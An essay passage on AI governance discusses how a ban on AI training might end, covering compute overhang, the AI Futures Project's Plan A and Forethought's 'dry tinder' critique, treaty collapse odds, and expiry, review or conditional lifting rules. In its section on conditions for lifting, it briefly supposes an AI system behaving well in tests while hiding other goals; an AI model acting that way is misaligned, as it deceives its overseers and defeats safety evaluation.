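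Repeal shows that a law's opponents had enough power to end it. Repeal is better evidence that the law failed when its opponents won because of the law's effects. Prohibition is a mixed case, because people were angry about crime and corruption, but the government also badly needed tax revenue from alcohol.

### Ending a ban on training

After repeal in 1933, officials could count legal sales from tax records, and voters who regretted letting their county go wet could often make it dry again. Harm came one drinker at a time, so a mistake in one county did not endanger the whole country. But for decades nobody measured the rise in infant deaths that Jacks and colleagues attribute to repeal.

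Lifting a training ban could be more abrupt. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* illustrates the concern with a hypothetical five-year ban on all progress in AI. Chips keep improving during the ban, so when it ends, developers can immediately train models with much more compute than anyone used before. AI abilities then jump to where they would have been without the ban, or close to it. The gap that builds up during the ban is called an overhang. A sudden jump could be worse for safety than steady progress, because researchers would have less time to study each generation of models and everyone else would have less time to adapt.

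The size of the overhang depends on what the government bans. A training ban on its own would let both chips and better methods accumulate. Adding a research ban would slow the development of better methods. Lifting a use ban would only let people run models that already exist, though the government could hardly reverse this once people had copies of the weights.

### Looking for overhangs in other technologies

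AI Impacts, a research group, searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for an overhang. It looked for a steady trend that paused because of an outside event, such as a war or a law, and then caught up rapidly because the technology's main input had improved during the pause. It found no clear example.

The land speed record came closest to catching up with its earlier trend after a pause. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, and it rose little until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and the record rose extremely fast for the next two years. It didn't quite reach the pre-war trend, and progress soon stopped again. Fast cars attract little money, so someone might have used a jet engine sooner if the record had mattered more.

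Optical cables fit the pattern better on a graph, but the pause had a technical cause. Engineers needed three improvements at once to make the next kind of cable work.

Prohibition looked promising as an example because American industry became more efficient in the 1920s and foreign producers kept making alcohol, but AI Impacts could not find comparable prices from before and after the ban. Americans drank less after repeal than before Prohibition, which doesn't suggest alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper, though the Depression makes this hard to judge.

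AI Impacts suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. Investors and skilled workers leave a banned field, and the workers may take years to come back. The input the industry relies on may also improve more slowly, since a banned industry buys less of it.

The last reason is weaker for AI if a ban leaves existing models in use. Companies would still want chips to run those models, and they could switch the chips to training as soon as the ban ended. Governments have also rarely stopped a technology, let its main input keep improving, and then removed every restriction. As AI Impacts argues, the lack of examples is a good reason not to assume that an AI ban would end in a sudden jump, but it doesn't show that a jump is unlikely under a plan that keeps adding chips.

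### Dry tinder

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would deliberately keep adding chips, partly because algorithms leak to secret projects more easily than chips do. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of the plan's authors, explains that plentiful compute would also let companies use safer but less efficient methods. For example, they could keep using models that reason in words people can read, even if models that reason in unreadable numbers would need fewer chips.

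Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares these chips to flammable buildings put up by people who are trying to control a fire. Forethought, a research nonprofit, calculates that the world's compute would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 in Plan A, and another hundredfold by 2040. By the AI Futures Project's own estimate, ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If compute grows by a factor of k, the explosion therefore speeds up by a factor of:

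5^(log₁₀ k)

A hundredfold increase gives 25, and a ten-thousandfold increase gives 625. An intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, and less than a day if it broke down in 2040.

Methods would also accumulate, because companies would publish even the algorithms the agreement forbade them to use. Anyone who broke the agreement could start using all the forbidden ones at once.

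How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would have been without the plan. As Forethought points out, someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is already 99 per cent likely to kill everyone loses little if the explosion happens faster. But someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent, and expects compute shortages to prevent an explosion, could think that Plan A's collapse would leave the world much worse off than if nobody had tried the plan.

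Plan A would make the chips easy to destroy. The United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia, close to China, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would stop working without regular messages from the other. If the deal broke down, both sides would destroy the new chips and go back to smaller, agreed stocks.

Forethought doubts that governments would go through with it. A country that caught its rival cheating would have to give up its own data centres too, and eventually the chip factories and robots that by then would make up most of its economy. Even a few days' hesitation could be too long. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, though both have their own interests and would bargain for them. A critic of the AI Futures Project adds that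 radar can detect a missile launch, but people would have to rely on experts, who often disagree, to tell them that a rival's AI had become dangerous.

Forethought leans towards the opposite approach, which is to stop building chips and improve software slowly. Software would leak to secret projects more easily. But governments could add chips later if they needed to, while they would find it very hard to destroy chips that had already been built.

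### The odds of cheating and of collapse

The AI Futures Project thinks a secret AI project would have less than a 10 per cent chance of success in its Plan A scenario, because the project would have to both stay hidden and progress fast enough. One team member put the chance of such a project succeeding undetected before 2040 at around 10 per cent, and the chance of the deal dissolving or seriously degrading by then at about 50 per cent.

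*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* also gives about 50 per cent for collapse or serious decline in the first ten years. But its author puts the risk from secret projects at about 20 per cent. That figure includes projects that are merely on course to overtake the deal and force the other countries to react, which may explain part of the difference. The author thinks a successful secret project would be slightly worse than a collapse, but not by enough to make it the bigger risk.

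All these numbers are judgements, because nobody has ever made an agreement like this and there is no record of how often they fail. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog also questioned whether poor odds would deter anyone. China might want to slow America down for its own sake, in which case it would benefit from signing the deal and running a secret project even if the project failed.

The 50 per cent figure is more worrying for a ban that needs to last longer. If the yearly risk were constant, it would be about 6.7 per cent, and the agreement would have a 25 per cent chance of lasting twenty years and a 12.5 per cent chance of lasting thirty. Partly for this reason, *Five counterintuitive insights* ranks a complete shutdown below Plan A. The yearly risk might fall, though, if countries got used to the agreement and came to trust the inspectors.

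Scott Alexander makes the same argument from arms control in Astral Codex Ten. The START treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted a few decades, but Russia suspended its participation in the last one in 2023, and it expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years before the United States withdrew. But the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, are both still in force. Alexander's examples show that an AI agreement could collapse quickly, but not how likely that is.

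### A ban that nobody can undo

Other people worry that an AI ban would last too long. AI Impacts argues that passing a restriction is usually easier than removing one. The coalition that won the ban still exists when it is time to lift the ban, and now it only has to defend the existing law. The industry that opposed the ban has probably lost money and influence.

Germany shut its oldest nuclear reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011, at first for three months. They never reopened, and the country closed its last reactor in 2023. A temporary halt in genetic engineering also led to lasting restrictions, though milder ones. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called for a pause in experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The next year, a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the pause with strict guidelines. Scientists have since relaxed some of them,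 but the rules are still tighter than they were before the pause.

The overhang could make a temporary AI ban permanent. As chips and methods accumulated, lifting the ban would look increasingly dangerous, so governments would have a stronger reason to extend it.

Bans are not always hard to repeal, since Prohibition was in the Constitution and still lasted less than fourteen years. But its harms were easier to see than those of an AI ban would be, because people could read about gang murders in the newspaper, while nobody can identify a patient whom a banned AI system would have cured. On the other hand, AI companies would keep more influence than the brewers did, because a training ban would let them go on selling their existing models.

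A permanent ban might also be dangerous. Alexander points out that AI could help prevent other disasters, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. As researchers make progress on alignment, building AI becomes less dangerous, while the danger of living without it accumulates. He thinks further delay will eventually do more harm than good, and he expects this to happen after decades, not centuries.

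### Expiry dates, reviews and conditions

Legislators can decide in advance how a ban will end, most simply by setting an expiry date. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic rifles for ten years, and the ban lapsed in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it. An expiry date doesn't guarantee an end, though. Congress also set expiry dates for some of the surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, then renewed those powers for years. Another drawback is that companies could stockpile chips and prepare large training runs to start the day after an AI ban expires.

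A scheduled review makes governments reconsider the ban without ending it automatically. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required its members to meet after 25 years and decide how long it should continue, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. A review lets people use what they have learned, but it also gives opponents a regular occasion to attack the ban.

The Superintelligence Statement and MIRI's draft would lift a ban only once certain conditions are met, such as broad scientific agreement that superintelligence is safe. This is the most direct way to make sure the ban lasts as long as the danger. But an AI system might behave well in tests while hiding other goals, so if governments insist on proof of safety, the condition may never be met. If they accept weaker evidence, companies will press them to declare the problem solved early.

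| Rule | Risk of ending too early | Risk of lasting too long |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | High, because the ban lapses if governments can't agree to renew it | Lower, but repeated renewals are common |
| Scheduled review, with the ban continuing by default | Moderate, since each review is a chance to attack the ban | Moderate, since doing nothing keeps it |
| Conditions for lifting | Depends on who judges and how much pressure they face | High if the condition is proof of safety |

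Governments could also lift a training ban in steps. Congress legalized weak beer eight months before spirits became legal again, and Plan A would raise its limit on AI abilities gradually. Suppose a ban limited training runs to 10²⁴ operations, and companies had enough chips for 10²⁸ by the time governments began to lift it. If governments tripled the limit every year, it would reach 10²⁸ in a little over eight years, and they could stop raising it if a new model turned out to be dangerous. This would only work while the agreement held, because if it collapsed, companies could use all their chips at once.
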